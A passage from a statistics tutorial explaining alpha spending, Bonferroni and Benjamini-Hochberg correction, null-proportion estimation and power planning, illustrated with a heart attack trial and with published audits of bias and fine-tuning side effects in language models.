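Testing every concept on every application would waste money on concepts that are clearly important or clearly irrelevant after a few hundred applications. Arcuschin and colleagues start with about 200 applications and add more in four to six stages, checking the results after each. Every check adds another chance of getting a small p-value by luck. According to *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of University of Washington lecture slides on clinical trials, a test at the 5% level has a false positive rate of 8.3% with two equally spaced looks at the data, 14.2% with five and 19.3% with ten.

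Alpha spending solves this by fixing in advance how much of the allowed error rate the test may use up by each point. A popular schedule, modeled on a 1979 proposal by O'Brien and Fleming, allows very little early on. For a one-sided test at level α, the total spent by the time a fraction *t* of the data is in is

spent(*t*) = 2 × [1 − Φ(*z*/√*t*)].

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and *z* is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α/2. At *t* = 1, the formula gives α. The slides work through a trial with a planned total of 200 deaths and α = 0.025, which makes *z* = 2.24.

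| Deaths so far | Fraction of data | Error rate spent so far | Cut-off in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.29 | 0.00003 | 4.00 |
| 110 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 2.81 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.025 | 1.97 |

At the first look, a useless drug has a 0.00003 chance of exceeding 4.00 standard errors, so that is the cut-off. By the second look, the total allowance is 0.0025, so the statistician sets the second cut-off at 2.81, which makes the chance of crossing at either look equal to that total. The last cut-off is calculated in the same way from the full 0.025. Without early looks it would have been 1.96, so allowing the trial to stop early raises it very little. The increase is somewhat larger with more looks. For five looks at the 5% level, *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists O'Brien-Fleming p-value thresholds that start at 0.000005 and end at 0.0417 instead of 0.05.

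In the bias search, each concept's Bonferroni threshold replaces α. But the published formula uses the running total as the p-value threshold at each stage, so the final stage still uses the full Bonferroni threshold, with nothing deducted for earlier looks. The guarantee therefore no longer holds exactly, though it isn't off by much. For a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0006, one earlier look halfway through the data raises a concept's false positive rate by less than 1% of its value, one at 90% of the data raises it by about 14%, and even unlimited looks could at most double it.

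Futility stopping drops concepts that are unlikely to pass. After at least 25 flipped decisions, the software simulates the rest of the test, assuming that the effect seen so far is the true one. If fewer than 1% of the simulated tests reach significance, it drops the concept. For example, when the concept was whether a résumé listed the candidate's pronouns, the acceptance rates were 27.5% and 29.1%, and the simulations showed no realistic chance of reaching significance. Futility stopping reduces power somewhat, but it doesn't weaken the error guarantee, because dropping a concept can't create a false discovery.

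The researchers estimate that the two stopping rules together cut the number of application pairs tested per concept by about 40%. This brought the total cost to about $5,000, or $97 per finding, instead of $7,500.

### Which hypotheses count toward *m*

A pipeline discards many hypotheses, so the auditor has to decide which ones to include in *m*. In their pseudocode, Arcuschin and colleagues divide 0.05 by the number of concepts before the first verbalization filter runs, but in their text they count only the concepts that pass it. For Gemma 3 27B on admissions, these counts are 79 and 16, which give thresholds of 0.0006 and 0.003.

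The paper's six exact p-values for individual findings in the main experiments pass under either count. But in a side experiment with 281 concepts, the paper states a threshold of 0.05/281 = 0.00018 and then reports a finding with a p-value of 0.001 as significant. That finding would pass if the correction counted only about 50 concepts. Either the software used the smaller count or the entry is a mistake.

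Hypotheses removed by a filter can safely be left out of *m* if, when the null hypothesis is true, passing the filter is independent of the p-value. Genetics researchers rely on this when they discard genes with too little activity to analyze. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, which describes software for comparing gene activity between groups, filters on each gene's average activity over all samples. That average doesn't show which group is higher, so it is independent of the p-value under the null hypothesis. *Filtering, FDR and power* points out that a smaller *m* allows a less strict threshold, but warns that the wrong filter can distort the p-values of true null hypotheses.

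The first verbalization filter, which uses only the model's answers to the original applications, meets the condition. If a concept has no effect, a flipped decision is equally likely to go either way, no matter how often the model mentioned the concept in those answers. Either count is therefore valid if the researchers chose it before seeing the results, and using the smaller one gives more power.

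Filtering on the test results themselves is not safe. Suppose all 200 hypotheses are false and the auditor keeps the 20 with the smallest p-values, then applies a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to those same p-values. Any p-value below 0.0025 will almost certainly be among the 20, so this amounts to testing all 200 at 0.0025. The chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.9975²⁰⁰, or 39%. Futility stopping also selects on results, and Arcuschin and colleagues rightly still count the concepts it drops. They also count those dropped by the second verbalization filter, a sensible precaution because that filter uses the same flipped decisions as the test.

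With McNemar's test, an auditor can safely filter hypotheses by the total number of disagreements between two models, ignoring their direction. As the earlier hedging example showed, fewer than 12 disagreements can never give a p-value as low as 0.00025. An auditor who sets that minimum in advance can drop the hypotheses below it and correct for only the rest.

Hypotheses can safely be filtered by any method before testing, as long as the filtering and the tests use separate data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also uses Bonferroni's correction, though its hypotheses concern headlines, restaurant reviews and political speeches, not model behavior. Its system, HypotheSAEs, uses a small neural network to break texts down into roughly a thousand features. The system picks the 20 that best predict an outcome, such as clicks, and a language model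 describes each in words. Because the system picks the features on training texts and tests them on held-out ones, the correction has to count only those 20, and the threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Over three datasets, 45 of 60 hypotheses passed, against at most 24 for any competing method.

### A separate guarantee for each run

Arcuschin and colleagues treat each of their 21 runs (seven models on three tasks) as its own family, so the 5% limit applies to each run separately. If the runs were independent and each had the full 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one across all 21 would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%.

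The 52 findings are more trustworthy than that figure suggests, because Bonferroni's correction also limits the expected number of false discoveries. If the p-values are valid, the limit is 0.05 per run, or about one across all 21 runs. That is roughly 2% of the 52 findings, although we can't tell which ones are false.

To limit the chance of any false finding in the whole study to 5%, the researchers would have to count every test in every run. Their filtering statistics imply 1,194 tests after the first verbalization filter, which gives a threshold of 0.00004. Five of the six exact p-values would still pass, but not the p-value of 0.00012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash favoring women in admissions by 4.3 points.

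The direction of the findings is another reason to doubt that many are flukes. For the six models other than Grok 4.1 Fast, all 22 gender findings favor women and all 21 findings on race or ethnicity favor minorities, whereas chance errors would point both ways. But these 43 findings are not independent evidence, because many are versions of the same bias tested on the same applications. A flaw shared by the rewrites could also push all the findings in one direction.

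The right family of tests depends on the claim. A bank that chose Claude Sonnet 4 for loans before the audit can rely on the guarantee for that model's run. A journalist who searches all 21 runs for the most striking result needs the threshold for the whole study.

### Why a third of the intervals include zero

Arcuschin and colleagues report that only 35 of their 52 findings, or 67%, have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. This seems inconsistent with all 52 having passed a test far stricter than the 5% level. A result that passes at 0.0006 lies at least 3.4 standard errors from zero, and a 95% interval extends only about two standard errors each way, so the matching interval can't include zero.

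The cause is that they calculated the intervals with the Agresti-Caffo formula, as their appendix describes. That formula is for two independent groups, whereas McNemar's test accounts for both versions coming from the same application. Ignoring the pairing makes the intervals much too wide. For Claude Sonnet 4's preference for ethnic minorities in loans, the published interval is 6.0 ± 3.3 points. The p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ implies a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a paired interval would be about ± 1.6 points.

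The same correction strengthens findings that look doubtful. GPT-4.1's 1.7-point preference for women in loans has a published interval of −0.9 to 4.2. The finding passed Bonferroni's threshold, so its standard error must have been at most about 0.5 points, which gives an interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7. The 67% mostly reflects the wrong formula and doesn't show how many findings are real, although the researchers cite it as a sign that most of theirs are not noise.

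Their advice to read the effect sizes as lower bounds is also doubtful. They argue that strict thresholds suppress borderline detections. That makes the number of findings a lower bound, but selection tends to inflate the effect sizes of the findings that pass, as it did in the table-lookup audit described earlier. Stopping early on a strong result inflates them further.

### When one false finding is too many

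Limiting the family-wise error rate makes sense when a single false finding would do serious harm. Suppose an outside auditor publishes ten findings about a lender's model, including one that the model treats applicants differently because of their religion. If that finding is false, the lender may be investigated for discrimination that didn't happen, and people will have reason to doubt the other nine. Limiting the error rate this way also makes sense when each finding leads to an expensive step, such as retraining a model or withdrawing it from use.

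The guarantee also covers any selection from the list. If the chance that the list contains a false finding is at most 5%, the chance that a journalist quotes a false finding from it is also at most 5%, however the journalist chooses. A limit on the average share of false findings does not give this protection, because the journalist may quote the most surprising findings, and those may be the false ones.

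By contrast, if an internal team screening a new model plans to retest every finding on fresh outputs, a false finding wastes a few dollars and an hour of someone's time, while a missed behavior may reach users. Researchers who compare the activity of thousands of genes face a similar choice, and *Filtering, FDR and power* argues that it is usually more sensible for them to limit the share of false positives among their findings than the chance of even one.

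## Benjamini-Hochberg: limiting the share of false findings

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) suits a team that will retest its findings, because it limits the false discovery rate instead of the chance of any false finding. The auditor chooses a limit *q*, such as 5% or 10%, before seeing the results. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *i*-th smallest with its own line, *iq*/*m*.
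3. Find the largest *i* whose p-value is at or below its line, and report the hypotheses with the *i* smallest p-values. If there is no such *i*, report nothing.

The first threshold, *q*/*m*, is the same as Bonferroni's, and the last is *q*. Holm's rule starts from the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that misses its threshold. BH finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and rejects the null hypotheses for that p-value and all smaller ones, even if some of those missed their own thresholds.

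Benjamini (2010) recalled in *Discovering the false discovery rate* that the original article on the procedure took five years and three journals to get into print. Critics objected to its simulations of 4 to 64 hypotheses because "no one uses multiple comparisons for problems with 50 or 100 tested hypotheses", but within a few years geneticists were testing thousands at a time.

### Fifteen p-values from a heart attack trial

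Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the rule with a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. One group of tests covered 15 outcomes, including death in hospital, and the investigators had reported the p-values without any correction. The nine smallest p-values are below, and the other six are all 0.324 or more.

| Rank | p-value | Line for *q* = 0.05 | Line for *q* = 0.065 | Adjusted p-value |
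|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0043 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 | 0.0087 | 0.0030 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 | 0.0130 | 0.0095 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 | 0.0173 | 0.0356 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 | 0.0217 | 0.0603 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 | 0.0260 | 0.0639 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 | 0.0303 | 0.0639 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 | 0.0347 | 0.0645 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 | 0.0390 | 0.0765 |

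At *q* = 0.05, the fourth p-value is the last one below its BH threshold, so BH reports four findings. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033 allows only the first three, which excludes the most important result, the reduction in deaths.

BH can report a finding even when its p-value is above its line, as the column for *q* = 0.065 shows. The sixth p-value, 0.0278, is above its line of 0.0260, but the eighth is just below its own line, so BH reports all eight.

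Each line tests a cut-off for the whole list, not a single hypothesis. If the auditor reports everything with a p-value of *t* or less, they should get at most *mt* false findings by chance, on average. A cut-off of 0.0278 allows 15 × 0.0278 = 0.42 false findings in a list of six, or 7.0%. A cut-off of 0.0344 allows 0.52 in a list of eight, or 6.5%. The longer list has a lower estimated share of false findings, so the sixth hypothesis can be on it. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their rule picks the cut-off that gives the most findings while keeping this estimate at or below *q*.

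Raising *q* from 5% to 6.5% doubled the number of findings. If an auditor tries several limits and keeps the one that gives the best list, the guarantee no longer holds at that limit.

BH can also remove most of the findings with p-values below 0.05. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, tested how 12 kinds of prompt edit relate to accuracy on five groups of reasoning tasks. Of the 60 differences, 11 had p-values below 0.05, and two survived BH at 5%. If no kind of edit had any effect, about three p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance. So several of the nine findings that BH removed are probably real, but their p-values are too large to show which.

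### Why the false discovery rate stays below *q*

Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, gives a short proof that BH controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent. If the p-value of one hypothesis whose null is true were replaced with zero, BH would report some number *r* of hypotheses, and *r* would depend only on the other p-values.

BH reports this hypothesis exactly when its actual p-value is at most *rq*/*m*. In that case the p-value is already below the cut-off, so changing it to zero wouldn't change the length of the list, and the real list also has *r* members. Because the tests are independent, *r* carries no information about this p-value, and the chance that it is at most *rq*/*m* is itself at most *rq*/*m*. If the hypothesis gets onto the list, it makes up 1/*r* of it. Its average contribution to the false discovery proportion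 is therefore at most

*rq*/*m* × 1/*r* = *q*/*m*.

The length of the list cancels out. With 200 hypotheses and *q* = 10%, a false hypothesis has a 1.5% chance of joining a list of 30, where it would be one-thirtieth of the findings. It has only a 0.25% chance of joining a list of five, where it would be one-fifth. Both products are 0.0005. If *m*₀ of the null hypotheses are true, adding up their contributions gives

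FDR ≤ (*m*₀/*m*) × *q*.

For the batch of 200 with 180 false hypotheses, a 10% limit therefore keeps the false discovery rate at or below 9%. The proof relies on independence, which may not hold when hypotheses share prompts and a judge.

### Adjusted p-values

Statistical software usually reports BH results as adjusted p-values. A hypothesis's adjusted p-value is the smallest *q* at which BH would report it. The software multiplies each p-value by *m*/*i*, then takes the smallest result among that hypothesis and all those ranked after it. For the sixth p-value in the trial, 15 × 0.0278/6 is 0.0695, but the seventh gives 0.0639, so both get an adjusted p-value of 0.0639. Reporting the hypotheses with adjusted p-values of at most 0.05 gives the same four findings as before.

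Adjusted p-values let readers apply their own limit without redoing the analysis. The reduction in deaths has an adjusted p-value of 0.036, which means that a list ending with this finding would meet a limit of 3.6%. It is easy to misread this as a 3.6% chance that the finding is false.

### Estimating how many null hypotheses are true

If half of the null hypotheses are false, BH with a 10% limit keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%, so it is stricter than the auditor asked for. John Storey proposed in 2002 to estimate the share of true nulls and loosen the lines to match. When a null hypothesis is true, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while real behaviors mostly give small p-values. Large p-values therefore come mainly from true nulls. For a chosen point λ,

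estimated share of true nulls = (number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ) × *m*).

In the heart attack trial, four of the 15 p-values are above 0.5. About half of the true nulls should have p-values that high, so the estimate is eight true nulls, or 53% of the 15. Storey's method, as *Bon-EV* describes it, uses that estimate in the BH lines, which become *i* × 0.05/8 instead of *i* × 0.05/15. The ninth p-value is now below its line, and the list grows from four findings to nine. These are all the p-values below 0.05, so an auditor would get the same list with no correction.

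An estimate based on four p-values is unreliable. It changes to 57% with λ at 0.3 and 44% with λ at 0.7. According to *Estimating the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses for Multiple Comparisons*, a small λ biases the estimate upward because more real effects get counted as nulls, and a large λ makes it noisier because fewer p-values remain. In the simulations of small studies in *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate*, Storey's estimates varied widely between repetitions and were often biased.

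Benjamini warns that BH may no longer control the false discovery rate once it uses an estimate of the number of true nulls, and that adjustments to the estimate matter most when tests are dependent or nearly all nulls are true. One common adjustment adds one to the count of large p-values. In the trial, this raises the estimate to 10 true nulls and cuts the list from nine findings to eight. *Adaptive Storey's null proportion estimator* (2023) proves that BH with a corrected estimate still controls the rate, but only for independent tests.

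Language model audits often meet both of Benjamini's conditions. If a proposer writes 50 versions of one false hypothesis and they all get p-values near 0.04, there are fewer large p-values, so the estimated share of true nulls drops when false findings are most numerous. In a comparison like the Harry Potter one, almost all nulls may be true, so there is little to gain from estimating their share. Plain BH is the safer default for a few hundred hypotheses.

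### What the guarantee leaves out

The limit on the false discovery rate applies to an average over many runs, so it guarantees little about a particular list, as the statistician Ernst Wit pointed out in a comment published with Benjamini's article. If an auditor uses a 5% limit and gets 40 findings, the number of false ones may be higher or lower than two. Even the average number of false findings in lists of 40 may not be two, because the limit applies to the average over runs with lists of every length.

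The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that any single finding is false. Suppose again that 20 of the 200 hypotheses describe real behaviors, and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting each one at the 0.05 level. With *q* = 10%, BH's cut-off is typically near 0.005, and about 9% of the reported findings are false. But that 9% is an average over strong and weak findings. A finding with a p-value right at the cut-off has about a 25% chance of being false, while one with a p-value of 0.00001 has a chance below 1%.

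Easy findings can therefore cause BH to report doubtful ones. Suppose the heart attack trial had included ten more outcomes on which everyone knew the treatments differed, all with p-values close to zero. The eighth-smallest of the original p-values, 0.0344, would then rank 18th of 25. Its threshold would be 18 × 0.05/25 = 0.036, so BH would report eight of the original 15 outcomes instead of four, with no new evidence about any of them. The guarantee would still hold for all 18 findings together, but not for the eight original outcomes on their own. A proposer that writes many obvious hypotheses has the same effect.

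This matters when someone acts on one item from a list. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) use BH in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* to list documents that a developer probably used to train a model, and suggest that such lists could support legal action. A limit on the average share of false accusations is relevant if a publisher sues over the whole list, but an author who sues over one book needs separate evidence about that book.

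### Three modified models

Pope and colleagues apply BH in the side-effects pipeline described at the start. They call its 200 groups of prompts "contexts." Of these, 135 come ready-made from the Persona prompt bank. The other two banks, BOLD (sentence openings from Wikipedia) and TruthfulQA (817 questions about misconceptions), have no suitable categories, so software grouped their prompts by meaning into 50 and 15 clusters, respectively.

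GPT-5 writes one hypothesis per context. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, acts as the judge and scores 120 to 400 held-out answers for each hypothesis, half from each model. A one-sided Mann-Whitney test follows, and BH at 5% is then applied to each bank separately, so each bank is its own family.

The researchers studied three modifications. For reasoning distillation, they compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. For knowledge editing, they changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by altering its weights directly. For unlearning, they compared Llama 2 7B with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. These are the average numbers of hypotheses that passed over three runs:

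| Modification | Judged answers per hypothesis | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 120 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 200 | 41.0 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 400 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.67 |

These figures come from the article's results table. For distillation, the article's text swaps the BOLD and TruthfulQA counts, which can't be right because it would mean 25 TruthfulQA hypotheses passed when only 15 were tested.

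As expected, the distilled model reasons step by step and stays on topic, and it rejects harmful statements more consistently than the original. The findings about the edited model were more surprising. One edit had made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where an eighteenth-century theater director died. Afterward, the model often mentioned Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union in response to unrelated prompts. It also described film actors as political prisoners and turned ordinary questions into psychological questionnaires. The model's probability of agreeing with each Persona statement had changed by an average of just 0.015, so a standard test that measures only that probability would have missed these behaviors.

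BH's cut-off rises with the number of hypotheses that pass. With 108 of 135 passing, the cut-off is 108 × 0.05/135 = 0.04, so the correction hardly changes the result. The weakest finding in the distillation runs had an average AUC of 0.593, whereas Bonferroni's correction would have required about 0.68. The share of false findings should still be low. If nearly all of the 108 are real, at most about 30 of the 135 null hypotheses are true, and BH limits the expected share of false findings to 5% × 30/135, or about 1%. This assumes that the p-values are valid and that the tests are independent enough for the guarantee to hold.

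For knowledge editing on the Persona bank, the three runs averaged 41 findings, with a standard deviation of 12. Each new finding loosens the cut-off for the rest, so a small change in the p-values can add or remove many findings at once, as in the heart attack trial.

### Thirty-six planted personas

To check whether the pipeline could find known differences, the researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a copy instructed to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu, a narcissist or someone interested in music. They tested 36 personas, ran the pipeline four times for each, and looked at the 35 contexts that were not about that persona.

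On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed. In every run, another model classified at least one of them as describing the planted persona. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, this model's labels matched those of two of the researchers 83% and 77% of the time, and the two researchers' labels matched each other 77% of the time.

Finding at least one match is an easy test, because each run has up to 35 chances. If the comparing model wrongly reported a match for 5% of hypotheses, independently each time, 83% of runs with 35 chances would find a match by luck. The share of contexts that produced a matching hypothesis is more informative. It averaged about 65%, ranging from 10% for the persona opposed to LGBTQ rights, which the model was reluctant to express, to 88% for the persona that wished to influence the world.

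This experiment shows the pipeline can detect large differences. But the experiment can't measure false discoveries, because the instruction changes the model's answers in nearly every context, so almost no null hypothesis is true. The hypotheses that didn't match the persona also passed easily, with an average AUC of 0.90. According to Pope and colleagues, most of them describe related but less specific traits. Evidently, a hypothesis can help a judge tell two models apart without naming the change someone made.

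### Does the pipeline invent differences?

Pope and colleagues conclude that the pipeline "does not hallucinate differences", based on the unlearned model and the Persona bank, where none of the 135 hypotheses passed. This is true of those runs, since a run with no findings has no false ones, but it is much less well supported as a claim about the pipeline in general.

Three runs with no findings are too few to show that a pipeline controls false discoveries. If all 135 null hypotheses are true, a valid BH procedure at 5% should report nothing in at least 95% of runs. But a faulty pipeline that produced false findings in half of its runs would still have a one in eight chance of reporting nothing in all three.

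The number of true null hypotheses is also unknown, because the two models do differ. Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing* that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not show that it is true. With 400 judged answers, a single difference on the Persona bank would need an AUC of about 0.60 to pass. The unlearned model's findings on BOLD had an average AUC of 0.588. A single difference of that size on the Persona bank would fail, but four or more together would pass. The empty list therefore rules out large differences but not a few small ones.

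The findings that did pass are also uncertain. On TruthfulQA, an average of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.9 implies that two hypotheses passed in one run and none in the other two, and those two findings could be real or false. If unlearning had no effect on these answers, three runs would still have about a 14% chance of producing at least one finding. This bank also has only about 54 questions per context, so 400 judged answers must include several to the same question. The Mann-Whitney test treats these answers as independent, which may make the p-values too small.

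Comparing a model with itself would be more conclusive. The auditor samples two sets of answers from one model, labels them A and B, and runs the whole pipeline. Every null hypothesis is then true, so every finding is false. With a 5% limit, no more than about five of 100 runs should produce any findings. Pope and colleagues report no such comparison. At their price of about nine cents per hypothesis, one run on the Persona bank would cost about $12, and 100 runs about $1,200, plus the cost of generating the answers.

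This check would catch errors in the test and leaks between the two halves of the data, but not a judge that mistakes long answers for hedged ones, since both sets of answers would be equally long. To catch such a judge, the auditor needs two models with different styles and a hypothesis that people have checked and found false.

### How the judge changes the count

The number of findings also depends on which model is the judge. Pope and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other judges. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed per prompt bank.

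| Modification | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 52.7 | 53.3 | 44.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 29.3 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| Unlearning | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

All three judges ranked the modifications in the same order, which supports the broad conclusion that distillation changed the model most and unlearning least. The individual findings vary more between judges. Across all three banks, knowledge editing produced 88 findings with Qwen, 42 with Gemini and 50 with GPT-5 nano. Unlearning produced ten with Qwen, one with Gemini and two with GPT-5 nano. The evidence for the side effects of unlearning that Pope and colleagues describe, such as blank answers and facts replaced by vague filler, therefore comes largely from one judge.

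Qwen may be the better judge. It separated the models' BOLD answers significantly better than the other two judges did, both after unlearning and after knowledge editing. A judge that can't tell the models apart will have an AUC near 0.5, so Qwen's higher scores suggest it noticed real differences. But Qwen may have recognized a model by its style instead of by the behavior in the hypothesis, and we can't tell which from the scores.

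BH can't resolve this, because its 5% limit applies to p-values calculated from one judge's scores. It tests the null hypothesis that those scores don't separate the models, which is not quite the same as the behavior being absent. An auditor could require a finding to pass with two judges, but that would shorten the list considerably. When Pope and colleagues compared judges on the same Persona hypotheses for the edited model, only about 14 of the 27 hypotheses that best separated the models by Qwen's scores were also in the top 27 by Gemini's.

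## How much power correction costs, and how to spend a query budget

Bonferroni's correction and BH both lower the p-value threshold, so they remove real behaviors from the report along with false ones. We can estimate how many real behaviors are lost using the batch of 200 hypotheses, which contains 20 real behaviors, each with an 80% chance of being detected at the 0.05 level.

### The batch of 200 after correction

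A one-sided test at the 0.05 level passes results that are at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. For a real behavior to pass 80% of the time, its results must average 0.84 standard errors more than that, or about 2.49. If the p-value cut-off is *t*, and *z* is the matching number of standard errors, the chance that a real behavior passes is

power(*t*) = Φ(2.49 − *z*),

where Φ(*x*) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00025 has *z* = 3.48, so the power is Φ(−0.99), or 16%. On average, the auditor finds about 3 of the 20 real behaviors.

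The BH cut-off is harder to calculate because it depends on how many hypotheses pass, which in turn depends on the cut-off. The two have to agree:

*t* = (*q*/200) × [180*t* + 20 × power(*t*)].

The bracket contains the expected number of hypotheses, both false and real, with p-values of at most *t*. With *q* = 10%, trying a few values of *t* shows where the two sides are equal.

| Cut-off tried | Real ones that pass | False ones that pass | BH line for that many findings |
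|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0100 | 11.3 | 1.8 | 0.0065 |
| 0.0025 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.0040 |
| 0.0052 | 9.4 | 0.9 | 0.0052 |

A cut-off of 0.01 is too loose, because the findings it produces justify only 0.0065. At 0.0025 there is room to loosen. The same calculation for other limits gives these averages:

| Procedure | Cut-off | Real findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 16 | 9 | 36% |
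| BH, *q* = 20% | 0.0153 | 12.5 | 2.8 | 18% |
| BH, *q* = 10% | 0.0052 | 9.4 | 0.9 | 9% |
| BH, *q* = 5% | 0.0017 | 6.6 | 0.3 | 4.5% |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.00025 | 3.2 | 0.05 | 1.4% |

In the BH rows, the false discovery rate is 90% of *q*, as expected for independent tests when 180 of 200 null hypotheses are true. The calculation ignores variation between audits, which changes the BH cut-off from run to run.

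These losses are large because the auditor collected only enough data for a single test. The number of samples needed for 80% power is proportional to (*z* + 0.84)², which is 6.2 without correction and 18.7 with Bonferroni's, so Bonferroni requires about three times as many samples per hypothesis. BH requires about 2.0 times as many at *q* = 5% and 1.7 times at 10%. Suppose model A hedges on 30% of medical questions and model B on 40%, and the models answer separate sets of questions. Finding that difference takes about 280 answers from each model with no correction, 465 with BH at 10%, and 840 with Bonferroni.

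Each additional hypothesis increases the required sample size by less than the one before. Bonferroni's correction requires 3.0 times the uncorrected sample for 200 hypotheses and 3.9 times for 2,000.

### How many judgments a hypothesis needs

Pope and colleagues give formulas for planning an audit in which a judge scores answers from two models. They measure a difference by its AUC, which is 0.5 when the judge's scores don't separate the models. Suppose the judge scores *N* answers, half from each model. If the models don't differ, the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 1/√(3*N*). It follows that

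smallest significant AUC ≈ 0.5 + *z*/√(3*N*)

and, for an 80% chance of detecting a given gap between the true AUC and 0.5,

*N* ≈ (*z* + 0.84)² / (3 × gap²).

For a gap of 0.12 at the 0.05 level, the second formula gives 6.18/0.0432, or 144 judgments after rounding up. At 0.05/135, the strictest threshold for the 135 hypotheses on the Persona prompts, it gives 412 judgments.

| Gap | Judgments at 0.05 | Judgments at 0.05/135 |
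|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 144 | 412 |
| 0.14 | 106 | 303 |
| 0.16 | 81 | 232 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it. At the strict threshold, detecting a gap of 0.06 would take about 1,650 judgments.

The two formulas calculate different things, and it is easy to plan with the wrong one. With 400 judgments, the smallest measured AUC that is significant at the strict threshold is 0.598. A behavior whose true AUC is 0.598 will pass only half the time, because its measured AUC is as likely to fall below that figure as above it. An 80% chance of passing requires a true AUC of about 0.62.

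Calculations at the strict threshold underestimate BH's power, because BH's cut-off loosens as more hypotheses pass. The formulas also treat every answer as independent, so they overestimate power when several answers share a prompt.

### More hypotheses or more samples

An audit's query budget is the total number of calls it may make to the target model. With a fixed budget, testing more hypotheses (breadth) leaves fewer samples for each one (depth). Suppose the budget allows 28,800 judged answers, which is 144 for each of 200 hypotheses. Suppose also that 10% of the hypotheses are real, each with a gap of 0.12, no matter how many the proposer writes.

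| Hypotheses | Judgments each | Real behaviors among them | Found by BH at 10% | Found by Bonferroni at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 72 | 40 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 144 | 20 | 9.4 | 3.2 |
| 150 | 192 | 15 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 288 | 10 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| 50 | 576 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The auditor finds the fewest real behaviors in the batch of 400, even though it contains the most, because 72 judgments are too few to detect any of them reliably. With a batch of 50, the auditor wastes judgments on behaviors that the test would have found with fewer. Bonferroni's correction favors fewer hypotheses than BH does. The best number of hypotheses would be higher if the real gaps were larger, and lower if the proposer wrote its best ideas first.

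An auditor who counts dollars has even more reason to favor depth. Pope and colleagues spent nine cents per hypothesis. Based on the token counts they report for the distillation audit, using GPT-5 cost about four cents to write each hypothesis and nearly three cents to summarize the results, while using the cheaper judge to score 120 answers cost less than one cent. One more judgment costs about $0.00008, so writing a hypothesis costs about as much as 500 judgments. At these prices, tripling the judgments for all 200 hypotheses, which restores 80% power under Bonferroni's correction, would cost less than $5.

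That figure excludes the cost of generating the answers, which Pope and colleagues did on their own hardware. If the target model is behind a paid interface, generating answers may cost far more than judging them. But if 20 hypotheses concern medical questions, the same set of held-out answers can test them all without weakening Bonferroni's guarantee. The limit may then be the number of distinct prompts, as it is with the small TruthfulQA bank.

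### Screening first and confirming on fresh data

An auditor does not have to use the same number of queries on every hypothesis. Futility stopping, described earlier, drops weak hypotheses during a test. A two-stage design drops them in a separate screening stage before testing.

An auditor can use half of the same 28,800 judgments for a screen, with 72 for each of the 200 hypotheses, and keep every hypothesis with a screening p-value of 0.20 or less. On average, about 16 real behaviors and 36 false ones pass the screen. The other half of the budget then provides about 275 fresh judgments for each remaining hypothesis, and the auditor corrects for 52 tests instead of 200. BH at 10% finds 15.5 real behaviors instead of 9.4, with about one false finding. Bonferroni's correction finds 10 instead of 3. With BH, the auditor gets almost as many real findings as with an uncorrected test, and an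 eighth as many false ones.

The guarantee holds if the final p-values come only from the fresh judgments and nobody rewrites a hypothesis after seeing those judgments. The screen can then be as crude as the auditor likes, relying on a cheap judge, a small sample or a person's hunch, because a false hypothesis that passed it by chance would also have to pass the final test by chance. Madras and colleagues use a similar division when they add a statistical test to existing auditing systems. They use half of the query budget to search for hypotheses and split the other half equally among those hypotheses to test them on new queries.

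A filter that reuses the test data needs more care, as the earlier example of keeping the 20 smallest p-values showed. *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments* (Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber, 2010) showed that some combinations of filter and test in the genetics literature could fail to control false positives.

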